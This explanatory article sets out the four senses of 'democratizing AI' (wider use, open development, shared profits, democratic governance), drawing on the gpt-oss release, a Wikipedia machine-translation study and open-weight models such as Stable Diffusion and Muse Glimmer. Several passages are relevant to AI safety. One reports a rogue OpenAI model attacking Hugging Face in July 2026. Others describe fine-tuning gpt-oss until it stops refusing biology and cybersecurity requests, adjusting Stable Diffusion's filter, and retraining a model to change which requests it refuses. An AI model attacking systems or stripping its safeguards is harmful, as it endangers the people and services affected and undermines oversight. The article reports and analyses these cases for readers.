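# What "Democratizing AI" Means: Wider Use, Open Development, Shared Profits and Democratic Governance

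## What "democratizing AI" means and where the phrase comes from

Technology companies, researchers, campaigners and governments use "democratizing AI" to mean spreading some part of artificial intelligence more widely. Depending on the speaker, that part may be tools cheap and simple enough for anyone to use, the ability to build and alter AI systems, the money made from AI, or a say in what companies build and release. Microsoft was using the phrase by 2016, and by the early 2020s researchers had begun to distinguish its meanings.

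The meanings of "democratizing AI" are easily mixed, as one product launch shows. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download for free. The accompanying policy statement, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), describes the release as putting AI in the hands of as many people as possible, giving developers, charities and governments the freedom to run and customize AI on their own machines, helping nations of all sizes take part in the AI economy, and advancing "US-led democratic AI" against an autocratic rival.

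These are separate claims, and any of them could be true without the others. Someone who chats with a copy of gpt-oss on a website can use the model but can't change it. A small firm could customize the model and still earn nothing from it. The fourth description concerns the country the model comes from, which has no bearing on who can afford to run it. OpenAI made the decision to publish the models, and it doesn't describe any public vote or consultation on it. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI's technical announcement, mentions only three outside groups in the safety work before release, all of them experts who reviewed the company's method for testing whether attackers could retrain the models to do harm.

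OpenAI published the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of these numbers and runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Before release, OpenAI altered the larger model as an attacker might, training it further on biology and cybersecurity material, and produced versions that no longer refused requests in those fields.

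"Open weights" means that a developer has made a model's weights available for download, often without the training data or code. "Open-source AI" is a stricter standard that also requires the code and enough information about the data to study and rebuild the system. United Nations University notes that gpt-oss doesn't meet this standard because OpenAI did not release the training code. Experts made a similar complaint in Fortune (2025), which described the models as "hardly" open while the training data and methods behind OpenAI's most advanced systems stayed private. Journalists and researchers often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that people can download and modify.

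Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals, values or rules it ought to follow. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. A demonstration in the OpenAI announcement gives a small example of alignment. A developer tells the model never to say "five" and to use a decimal between four and five if it must. When a user asks it to count to five, the model counts to four and finishes with "about 4.9". It follows the developer's rule, so the user doesn't get the count they asked for. When arguments about democratizing AI involve alignment, they are mostly about who had the right to write the rules, which is a separate problem from whether a model obeys them.

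### Four senses of the phrase

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that people propose to spread, each with its own recipients and methods. Several later papers use this classification.

| Democratization of | What spreads | To whom | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | AI tools and the benefits of using them | The general public | Lower prices, simpler interfaces, help with fitting the tools into people's work, better internet access |
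| Development | The ability to build, modify or study AI systems | Academics, independent developers, smaller laboratories, people with little programming experience | Model sharing, computing power, coordinated projects, training, no-code tools |
| Profits | Money made by the organizations that build and control AI | People and countries outside those organizations, including workers who lose jobs to automation and creators whose work trained the models | Philanthropy, taxation, pledges to give away very large profits, licence payments |
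| Governance | Influence over decisions about how AI is built, released, used and regulated | The people those decisions affect | Legislatures and regulators, bodies that bring several interests together, online participation, assemblies of citizens chosen by lot |

These kinds of democratization can conflict. If the public wants a system restricted, following its wishes means closing off the model access that wider development depends on. People can also benefit from an AI system without being able to use it themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery, which is useful to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers but could also be used to design toxins. A few approved users could run it under controls while the resulting medicines went to everyone who needed them.

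The philosopher Ting-an Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, uses three of the four senses and leaves out profits. She adds that the meaning of "AI" changes along with the meaning of "democratize": AI can be a tool that people use, a field of innovation that they join, or a domain that they govern. Two people can therefore agree that they want to democratize AI but mean different things by both "democratize" and "AI", which explains much of the misunderstanding between people who use the phrase.

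Seger and colleagues based their classification on public statements by AI laboratories and their leaders, drawn from company web pages, launch announcements, recorded talks and a magazine interview. They concentrate on laboratories because these influence the technology. They give no sampling method, so the paper shows that people voice all four ideas, but not how often.

Their evidence that speakers use the word "democratize" in all four senses is also less consistent than the list suggests. For use, they cite Microsoft, which explicitly said it wanted to democratize AI. For profits, they cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who spoke of "real democratisation" and said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the West Coast of the United States. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach all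 of humanity but, as they acknowledge, does not use the term. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as hoping to see the governance of advanced AI "widely and fairly shared", but that sentence does not use the term either.

In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, a shorter account for the Carnegie Council, Seger (2024) credits the governance sense mainly to civil society organizations, such as the Collective Intelligence Project, and says that governments and civil society often press the concern about profits. By her account, two of the four senses owe much to people outside the industry.

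More recently, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) puts "Democratization" first among OpenAI's stated principles. Under that heading, it says that everyone should have access to AI and that democratic processes, rather than laboratories alone, should settle key decisions about it. It lists the sharing of wealth under a separate principle, "Universal prosperity".

"Democratizing" also seems to have a similar range of meanings outside Silicon Valley. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) cites a study by Rubeis and colleagues of 35 articles on medical AI, in which the word covered everything from data access to the governance of AI.

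Seger and colleagues find that when people talk about democratising AI use, development or profits, they use "democratisation" "almost synonymously" with "increasing accessibility". This is plausible for use and development but a stretch for profits, since a person can receive a cheque without ever using an AI system, and Seger and colleagues have to write of "access to profits" to make it fit. Still, the three senses differ from the fourth, governance, in how much control a company keeps. It can cut its prices, publish its weights or give money away on terms that it sets itself, and it can reverse course next year, but if it shares governance, it has to accept decisions made by others. Seger and colleagues also argue that governance takes precedence over the other three, and they advise anyone who only means "available to everyone" to say "broad accessibility".

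### Legitimacy and public oversight

The governance sense draws on the concept of legitimacy from political theory. A decision is legitimate when it is rightly made by those entitled to make it. A decision can be popular or turn out well and still lack legitimacy. Suppose a company's shareholders vote to release a powerful model, and the model does only good. The good results would not show whether the shareholders were entitled to decide for everyone else.

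Many writers instead use "legitimacy" to mean people's acceptance of a decision or of the process behind it. Seger and colleagues define it as "a state of acceptance that the decision-making process was fair and well-considered". A survey can measure acceptance, but it can't settle moral standing, which is a judgement about who had the right to decide. A decision can have either one without the other. A firm might run a well-publicized user poll that most people regard as fair, although it left out everyone who does not use the product but has to live with its effects. An elected parliament might pass an AI law within its powers that half the country resents.

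*Democratising AI* defines legitimacy in terms of acceptance, but its discussion of methods also relies on the moral sense of the word. It warns that open participation exercises attract self-selected people and so have only "a weak claim to democratic legitimacy", and it prefers panels chosen by lot to mirror the population. This objection is about who took part, so it would hold even if every onlooker were content with the result. Later claims that some procedure makes AI "legitimate" need the same check, because evidence that participants felt well treated supports acceptance but does not settle whether the procedure is morally legitimate.

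Public oversight is the public's continuing ability, directly or through accountable bodies, both to learn what an AI developer does and to make it change or stop. Seger and colleagues mention a proposal to model an AI regulator on the US Food and Drug Administration. Such an agency would provide public oversight if it answered to an elected government, could demand a developer's test results and hold back a release, and continued to do so after the first model shipped. A one-off consultation, however well run, would not provide this continuing oversight.

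### An older word for cheap technology

English took "democratize" from the French *démocratiser*, and Merriam-Webster's *Democratize* dates its first known use to 1794, in the sense "to make democratic". For most of its history the verb had little to do with technology, but the same entry now includes an example from October 2025 in which the internet has democratized the reading of Thomas Pynchon's difficult novels. Here the verb means helping more people get through the novels, without any reference to voting.

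Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Type Error*, a blog post on sales language, illustrates the change in meaning with two phrases. To democratize Ecuador is to bring more democracy to Ecuador, and it would be absurd to read the phrase as supplying more Ecuador. "Democratizing robotics" "means more robotics for more people, not more democracy". Because the two phrases share the same grammar, the second gains dignity from its likeness to the first. Mitchell thinks that advertisers and activists alike get away with this even when they can show no clear connection between what they are selling and any democratic institution. He also grants that meanings change. Dictionaries record the newer sense, so it would be hard to call it a mistake.

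People spoke about technology in both ways well before the current wave of AI. In 1999 the journalist Thomas Friedman described globalization as, in part, a democratization of technology, finance and information, meaning that far more people could get them. In the same year the philosopher Andrew Feenberg argued that democratizing technology means opening its *design* to interests and values that usually have no part in it. Critics of usage like Friedman's called what it described "massification", meaning that more people have the technology but no more of them influence how it is made.

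Seger and colleagues use 3D printing as their example of the access sense. In the mid-2000s, 3D printers were expensive, proprietary industrial machines. Then Fab@Home, launched in 2006, and a similar project, RepRap, offered open designs that hobbyists could build themselves, and consumer models followed. By the early 2010s people spoke of the "democratisation of 3D printers", meaning that ordinary buyers could acquire, build and operate one. The example mixes two of the four senses, since the owner of an open design could tinker with the machine as well as print with it, but it does not involve the governance sense.

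AI companies adopted the word in this sense. IBM's *Democratizing AI* traces the idea to Microsoft's declaration of 2016 and describes democratized use as access for people who are not machine-learning experts. Meta spoke of democratizing access in 2022, when it shared the large language model OPT-175B with outside researchers. Hugging Face, a platform where developers exchange models, included democratization in its stated purpose. Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, adopted the motto "AI by the people, for the people", after Abraham Lincoln's description of popular government. The word had earlier been used about the price of products, and by this point it was again linked to self-government, although the public was still receiving a product.

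*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that the word "democratizing" is misleading because it sounds political but describes an economic agenda. That seems about right when the phrase means wider access to AI, but it does not fit proposals for citizens' assemblies or regulators.

### AI for democracy, and AI from democracies

Lin distinguishes democratizing AI, which brings democratic values into how AI is made and run, from "AI for democracy", which uses AI to support democracy as a system of government. Her example of the latter is a set of international challenges that the Biden administration announced in 2021 to encourage "democracy-affirming technologies".

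Much of the sizeable literature on AI's effects on democracy covers harm as well as help. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) classifies the ways AI may threaten or contribute to public discourse, fairness and democratic institutions. In the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues compares decisions led by human experts with decisions based on AI, and examines how citizens judge the legitimacy of AI in public services, where legitimacy means acceptance. Using AI to support democracy and giving the public control over AI are separate projects, and either can go ahead without the other. An election office might answer voters' questions with a chatbot the public has no control over. A citizens' assembly might set the rules for an AI system that reads X-rays and has nothing to do with politics.

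Some arguments combine the two. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that outsiders can download and modify without the company's approval, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto alongside it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg lays out Meta’s new vision for AI* (2026), he holds that the biggest risk of AI is that one government or a few companies gain too much control over it and democracy suffers. In this argument, wider use and development are a means of protecting democracy. One could accept that prediction without thinking that the public had any part in Meta's decision to release the model.

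The other related term is "democratic AI", meaning AI that democratic countries build. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reported that Altman wanted it to defeat "authoritarian AI". In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centres, and defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protects and incorporates "long-standing democratic principles" (OpenAI, 2025). Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, limits on governments that would use it to amass control, and a free market. The company said that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI.

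As written, the definition concerns principles that a firm in any country could try to meet. In practice, the label tends to depend on the firm's country. In a security document for the same programme, OpenAI writes of promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI", and its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) contrasts democratic AI with China's "autocratic version of AI".

The programme's first deal was with the United Arab Emirates, which Computer Weekly describes as an oppressive autocracy, and experts quoted in its article were sceptical that such a deal would spread democratic values. The deal is consistent with the label "democratic AI" if the label depends on who supplies the AI, but it is hard to see how the label applies if the people living under the AI need some say in it. In *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, Justin Hendrix (2025) asks what a partnership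 with Washington is worth to democracy when, as he sees it, democracy in the United States is itself faltering.

A rival use of "democratic AI" is much closer to the governance sense. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) uses the term for AI systems when democratic systems have substantively influenced or directly controlled their development, alignment and governance. To count as democratic in this sense, a decision process must give participants a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from "democratization" as making AI open and accessible. By this definition, gpt-oss has only a weak claim to be called democratic AI, because the nearest thing to democratic influence in OpenAI's account of the release is that the company designed the models to fit the White House's policy on open weights.

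## Democratization as wider use

When anyone can use a tool that once took expertise or wealth to operate, defenders of this kind of democratization expect opportunity to become more equal, because people without money or training can do what only the well-off could do before. They also expect power to spread, because individuals gain abilities that used to belong to large organizations.

### From Microsoft's campaign to OpenAI's

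In September 2016 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the goal of democratizing AI at a company conference in Atlanta. In the speech, which Microsoft published as *Satya Nadella: Microsoft Ignite 2016* (2016), he said the world had about 30,000 books before the printing press and 12 million fifty years later. He argued that printing and then the web had made information plentiful, but people still had limited time and attention to make sense of it. AI could help, he said, so the next step was to "democratize creation and access to intelligence".

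Under his plan, Microsoft would build agents such as its voice assistant Cortana, put AI into every application people already used, offer the same capabilities to outside developers, and rent out a supercomputer through the cloud. Microsoft's "Democratizing AI" page describes this as taking AI "from the ivory towers". That November, in *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016), the company added that everyone deserves to benefit from AI breakthroughs and said it shared this ambition with OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

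Only the first two parts are strictly about use, since the other two serve people who build things. Nadella's evidence was mostly about reach. He said 133 million people used Cortana each month, and more than 300 million used SwiftKey, a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Those figures count people who had the product, but don't measure what it did for them. A few of his examples described benefits, such as an Indian eye institute that used Microsoft's tools to make eye care affordable, and features in Word that help students with dyslexia to read.

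Nadella's comparison to the printing press is a good one, though perhaps not quite in the way he intended. Twelve million books is a large supply, but they are of little use to people who can't read. If AI is like printing, it matters a great deal what the equivalent of literacy is.

Ten years later, OpenAI (2026) makes much the same claim in its public policy agenda of June 2026, saying that AI "can empower everyone to achieve their goals" and that society as a whole will benefit. In the company's principles, published that spring, Altman also makes the argument about power, presenting giving AI to as many people as possible as the alternative to a future run by a few companies.

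Seger and colleagues give examples of how wider use could promote equality. A chatbot can offer medical advice to someone who can't afford a doctor or lives too far from one. It can also draft a formal complaint for someone whose schooling or grasp of the language would otherwise have kept them from complaining. Richer or better-educated people already had this kind of help, so the people with the least should gain the most. Wide release also shows developers how people use and misuse their products in situations the developers would not have thought to test in a laboratory.

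### How access widens

Companies usually get around the barrier of price by offering a free tier, a free version of a service alongside better versions for subscribers. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Roughly eleven in twelve users therefore pay nothing. OpenAI had earlier reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

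Free users don't get everything, however. At the same briefing, OpenAI extended its "dots", agents that run all the time and act without waiting for a prompt, to the $20-a-month Plus plan. It had launched them in September for its Pro plan and some business customers, and it has not said whether people without a subscription will get them. In December 2026, an agent that watches your email and browses the web for you therefore cost $240 a year. Dots had reached a cheaper plan within about three months, which supports the optimists, but paying customers still got the newest tools first, a pattern Seger and colleagues had noticed in 2023.

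A plain-language interface removes a different barrier, the need for technical skill. Nadella had already promised in his speech bots that could follow an ordinary conversation. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it reached a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. It was both free and easy to use, so its rapid growth doesn't show which mattered more.

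AI also has to work in the user's own language. Twelve of the fifteen economies with the fastest proportional growth in use are in Asia, according to *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026), the Brazilian newspaper JC's account of Microsoft's research. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to models that handle local languages better. Models' accuracy on Japan's professional examinations, for instance, rose from about 50% to over 90%. Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact.

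None of this helps people who are offline. In November 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that 6 billion people used the internet that year and 2.2 billion did not (ITU, 2025). Most of those offline live in low- and middle-income countries. Mobile broadband covers nearly everyone, so signal is no longer the main obstacle, but ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) describes persistent gaps in quality and affordability. People in wealthy countries use nearly eight times as much mobile data as people in poorer ones (CADE, *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*).

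Microsoft also tries to measure the share of people who use AI. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 had used a generative AI product, such as a text or image generator, during the quarter. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reported that the figure was 18.8% by the second quarter.

| Share of people aged 15–64 who used generative AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
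|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. In relative terms it barely changed, because use grew by about 5% in both, and a working-age person in the North was still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as one in the South. It would be fairer to say that wider use hasn't yet narrowed the gap.

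Having AI laboratories nearby doesn't guarantee wide use either. The United States ranked 21st in AI use in the first quarter, at 31.3%, while the United Arab Emirates stood at 70.1%. Microsoft attributes low use in poorer countries to unreliable electricity, scarce fast internet and a lack of training in digital skills, rather than to lack of interest. Use in the Global South fits the optimists' account rather well, because learning and new skills make up a larger share of it than in the North, where searching for information and recommendations dominates.

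These numbers are rough. Microsoft takes anonymized data from its own platforms and scales them up to account for differences in devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The count also leaves out some newer services, and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that China's rate should rise once Microsoft includes them. Someone who tried a chatbot once in three months is counted the same as someone who relies on it every day.

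### A natural experiment on Wikipedia

Counting users can't show who benefits from AI. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) comes closer to showing this by tracking what happened when more than 100 Wikipedia communities received the same AI tool for the same task, most of them at the same time.

Wikipedia has over 300 language editions, and since 2015 volunteers have had a tool for translating articles between them. The tool drafts a translation beside the original, and an editor corrects the draft before publishing it. The early translation engines were weak. In January 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, added Google's neural machine translation, which works on whole sentences. In published tests, it had made 55% to 85% fewer errors than older methods when translating between major languages. The study therefore compares good machine translation with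 poor machine translation, rather than with no machine translation.

Zhu and Walker examined 132 Wikipedia language editions from 2017 to 2020, containing about 540,000 translated articles. Google's translation engine became available for 78 of these languages in January 2019 and another 12 by August 2020. Google Translate did not support the remaining 42, which served as the comparison group. This was a natural experiment because no Wikipedia community chose whether or when it got the engine. An agreement between the Wikimedia Foundation and Google set the timing, and Google's existing language support determined which languages were included.

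Zhu and Walker used difference-in-differences. They used the unsupported languages and the months before the change to estimate how many translations each edition would have produced without Google's engine, then subtracted that estimate from the actual number. The method relies on the supported and unsupported languages following similar paths if nothing had changed, which is not obvious here because the languages Google left out were not a random sample. But the two groups had moved in parallel before 2019, and Zhu and Walker found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the engine had arrived six months early. A second comparison, of the first 78 languages with their own earlier record, gave a similar result.

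Over the whole period, each edition gained an average of 71.2 more translated articles a month, an increase of about 83% over the earlier average of 85.4. That is a big effect for a change of software. The paper's headline figure of 139% covers only the last six months, when the gain had grown to 119 articles a month.

The extra articles were of reasonable quality. Editors deleted a smaller share of translations than before, a score based on references and layout rose very slightly, and each new article settled at 80 to 90 views a month, the same as older translations. Zhu and Walker also estimate 12.3 million additional page views over two years, but they count only one month of views for each added article, so the true figure is probably much higher.

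They call the mechanism "expertise unbundling". Translating an article used to require both knowledge of the subject and fluency in the second language, but the machine now supplies much of the fluency. This is a precise version of the optimists' argument, and the evidence on total output supports it.

The gains were very uneven, though. To see who got them, Zhu and Walker fitted this equation, leaving out the 12 languages that joined late:

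$$Y_{it} = \alpha\, GT_{it} + b\,(GT_{it} \times X_i) + \gamma_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the number of translations into language $i$ in month $t$. $GT_{it}$ is 1 once the language has Google's engine and 0 otherwise, and $X_i$ describes the community's resources. $\gamma_i$ accounts for permanent differences between languages, $\delta_t$ accounts for whatever affected all languages in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise. The coefficient of interest, $b$, measures how the engine's effect changes with the community's resources.

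Zhu and Walker sorted the editions into tenths by number of active editors, then by existing articles, then by readership. Each time, the best-resourced tenth gained three to four times as much as editions in the middle and more than ten times as much as the smallest. French, Spanish, Italian and Arabic were among the editions with large gains. The gains did not track translation quality, so Google's translating big languages better does not seem to explain the pattern. The pattern also held when Zhu and Walker scaled the gains to each community's size. They call this a correlation because editors were not assigned to languages at random.

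The share of translated articles that came from English also rose, from 68% to 81%. At the same time, translations became more evenly spread across the receiving languages, by a standard measure of diversity, so the smaller languages were at least not shut out. This is in slight tension with the finding about large editions, and Zhu and Walker treat the two together as a paradox.

Women are the subject of 17.7% of biographies on English Wikipedia but 37.2% of those translated after the change, which suggests that editors used the time they saved to fill a gap they cared about. The gain was much smaller for articles about places in sub-Saharan Africa, at 0.4 articles a month. Zhu and Walker attribute this to a shortage of both source articles and local editors.

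The benefits of machine translation depended on editors, much as those of the printing press depended on literacy. Someone has to check a draft in Lao, and a community with few editors can check few drafts. Equal access raised output in most places but still left the better-off communities further ahead, which counts against the view that access alone equalizes. This doesn't justify withholding the tool, because most small communities were better off with it.

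These results may not hold for today's chatbots, because the data end in 2020 and the tool did one job inside a community with its own reviewers and rules. A person asking a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract needs no team of editors, so the bottleneck that held back small Wikipedias may not apply. Zhu and Walker leave open whether newer systems, which depend less on human help, will equalize more or create new inequalities between people who can use them well and check their answers and people who can't. The study also counted articles and page views, which are weak evidence of whether readers' lives improved.

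### Uranium and printed guns

Equal access to AI might not be good even if it were achieved. *What’s Democratic About ‘Democratizing AI’?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and four colleagues, including the political scientist Rob Reich, argues that large AI models may carry dangers similar to those of other widely available technologies. In the 1950s, American parents could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a science kit that contained real uranium. The paper points out that people are now grateful for rules against making such kits widely available. It also cites the 3D printer, which lets its owner make a plastic gun that might pass through a metal detector. For AI models, the dangers include tailored disinformation, accurate instructions for cooking methamphetamine, and nonsense that looks like science.

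The objection refutes the idea that wider access is always good, since one bad case is enough to do so. It doesn't show that wider access to AI is bad, and Acosta-Navas and colleagues grant that democratizing access to AI is "not necessarily a bad thing".

The natural reply is that most uses of AI are nothing like handling uranium. People look things up, ask for recommendations and study. A letter to the housing office written with AI may be worth a lot to the sender and endangers nobody. Radioactive ore taught a child little that a safer kit could not have. On this view, governments should restrict the few dangerous applications and leave the rest alone. They might, for example, limit a drug-discovery system to approved researchers.

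A general-purpose chatbot's harmless uses can't be released separately from its harmful ones, because the same model that helps with homework can also help make methamphetamine if its safeguards fail. A printer is therefore a better comparison than uranium, since it is also a general tool whose owners mostly make harmless things. But counting the harmless uses isn't enough to judge whether wider access is good overall, because a rare use can be bad enough to outweigh a great many ordinary ones.

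The reply is strongest for services that run on a company's own computers, where the company can refuse some requests and still answer the others. The company can also release a system in stages, starting with a weaker version and adding stronger ones as it learns how people use the system. Seger and colleagues recommend this where misuse is a worry. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how severe the worst uses are and how well safeguards hold, and neither the uranium kit nor the usage figures can settle it. The case for wide access looks strong for translation, tutoring and letter-writing.

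### What a free user gains

A tenant who has never written a formal letter can use a free chatbot to dispute a rent increase. It lets her state her case in the language the landlord's office uses, without asking anyone for a favour. If she would otherwise have stayed silent, this is about as clear a benefit as wider use can offer.

The chatbot gives her more power to act, but not necessarily more power relative to the landlord, who can use the same chatbot and can also pay for an agent and a lawyer to check its work. She also has no control over the chatbot, which the company can alter or withdraw.

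## Democratization as open development

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back. Supporters of open development want many more people to have this independence from developers so they can adapt AI systems, study them or build new ones.

When the start-up Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, hobbyists could download a model that had taken a data centre to train, then run and alter it at home. The company called this "democratizing image generation". Training took about a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 data-centre processors, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The finished model ran on an ordinary consumer graphics card, and by the time of the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* later in August, it needed only 6.9 gigabytes of the card's memory.

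### The case for letting outsiders build

People usually know their own needs better than a distant company does. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, argued that everyone should be able to build the technology for themselves because only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Seger and colleagues connect this argument to a worry that a few laboratories with a narrow range of staff make products that work worse for people of other backgrounds. Even a well-meaning firm in California may not know what a Vietnamese clinic needs, or may see too few paying customers there to find out.

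Stability AI (2023) made its fullest case for open models in a submission to a US Senate subcommittee. One example was a bank, which has to audit any model it relies on, train it without showing customers' records to another company, and keep control of the result. An open model allows all three. The company also wanted a digital economy "that isn't dependent on a handful of firms for critical technology". It compared open models to Linux, the free operating system behind much of the web, and to Android, which ran 72% of the world's smartphones and supported more than 200 manufacturers. Android is a slightly weaker example because Google steers its development.

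Supporters also expect more builders to bring faster progress. Kevin Scott of Microsoft argued that technology companies can't imagine all the valuable uses of AI, and that hundreds of millions or even billions of people should be able to build with it. Stable Diffusion was a joint effort led by a researcher at the company Runway and another at LMU Munich, a German university, with training images supplied by the volunteer group LAION.

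Open development can be very fast. Google researchers described a technique for imitating a visual style but kept their code private because they feared that people would use it to deceive. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion within 11 days and then published it. Supporters of openness promise this kind of rapid progress, but here it also made Google's caution pointless, and faster progress is only good if safeguards keep up with it.

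Outsiders can also find flaws in open models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 open letter in defence of open weights, whose signatories warn that closed models can fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. For example, a rogue OpenAI model attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

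People who make this argument often cite the security record of open-source software, but AI models are harder to inspect and repair. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read 30 billion weights that way, so outsiders find a model's flaws mostly by testing it. Openness helps people find a faulty model much more than it helps anyone withdraw it, because old copies stay in use after the developer publishes a corrected version. Users may also be able to change a model's safeguards. Stability AI, for example, released Stable Diffusion with a filter for unwanted images and told users they could readily adjust the filter's settings.

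The broadest argument for open development is that it helps prevent the concentration of power. In Meta's August 2026 manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, justice would be fairer than it is now. He calls open source "a positive and important force for empowering people" and a guard against centralization. Clément Delangue, a founder of Hugging Face, has similarly warned against leaving machine learning to a few companies with a poor record of serving the wider community.

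Zuckerberg promises less than he argues for. He commits to "resume releasing some open source models", which Meta will choose. A year earlier, he had written that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. His lawyer example also assumes that everyone's lawyer is about equally good. If the newest and best models stay private, the company will have a better lawyer than the decent one available to the public.

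### What a developer can share

Publishing a model is only one way to open AI development to more people. Each shared resource lets outsiders do something different, and most are more useful in combination.

| What is shared | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Send the model requests and build an app around it | Control over the model, which the provider can change or withdraw |
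| Weights | Run the model privately, alter it and test it without permission | A record of how the developer made it |
| Training code | Study the training method and repeat it | The data and the machines |
| Training data | Look for bias and gaps, and add missing material | The machines |
| Documentation | Learn the model's intended uses and known limits | A way to check the developer's account |
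| Computing power | Train or run models too large for their own equipment | Data and skilled people |
| Training courses | Learn to build and adapt models | Equipment to practise on at scale |
| No-code tools | Make a simple custom model without programming | Much control over the system underneath |

Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer no-code tools, and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot help less experienced programmers write software. But Seger and colleagues note a concern that people who rely on such assistants write less secure code and are overconfident in it.

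A developer can also stop short of full openness by sharing a model only with approved researchers, but such limits don't always hold. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA language model in 2023, and within about a week the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network.

### Adapting a model to Wolof

Suppose a university team in Dakar wants a model that can answer farmers' questions in Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language. The team downloads Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose Apache 2.0 licence lets them alter the model and share or sell the result without paying Meta. Meta can't revoke the licence.

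Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 100 languages, according to Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026). Each weight normally takes two bytes, so the full model fills nearly 60 gigabytes of memory. Meta offers a compressed version that stores each weight in about half a byte, which brings the language weights under 20 gigabytes. The whole package fits on a computer with 24 or 32 gigabytes of suitable memory. It runs without an internet connection, which would help in a village with poor coverage.

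Running the model is the cheap part. To train it further, a computer usually has to store several other numbers for each weight: the direction in which to adjust it, a more precise copy of it, and two running averages that keep the adjustments steady. Together with the weight itself, these take about 16 bytes:

$$30 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 480 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That would fill at least six data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, before the team has loaded any Wolof text.

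Low-rank adaptation is a common way around this. The weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The team leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and trains two much smaller ones, $B$ and $A$, whose product serves as a correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, it contains 25 million numbers. If $B$ is 5,000 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 5,000, together they contain 160,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Only these 160,000 need the extra memory for training, so the job could fit on a single large processor, which the team might borrow or rent by the hour.

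With this method, the team can teach the model local names for crops and pests, make it answer in short spoken-style sentences, and change which requests it refuses. A small correction works best when the model already has some ability in Wolof. If its Wolof is very poor, the team will need far more text and will probably have to train many more of the weights.

With the weights alone, the team can't rebuild Muse Glimmer, look up which Wolof texts Meta used, or check whether its own test questions were among them. If the team finds that the model learned bad farming advice, it can train the model against that advice but can't remove the source and start again. Meta also trained Muse Glimmer partly on the outputs of Muse Spark, a much larger model, so a faithful rebuild would also require that model.

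Heavy training on Wolof can make the model worse at French, which many of the same users speak. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, but the team doesn't have it and will have to use whatever French text it can find.

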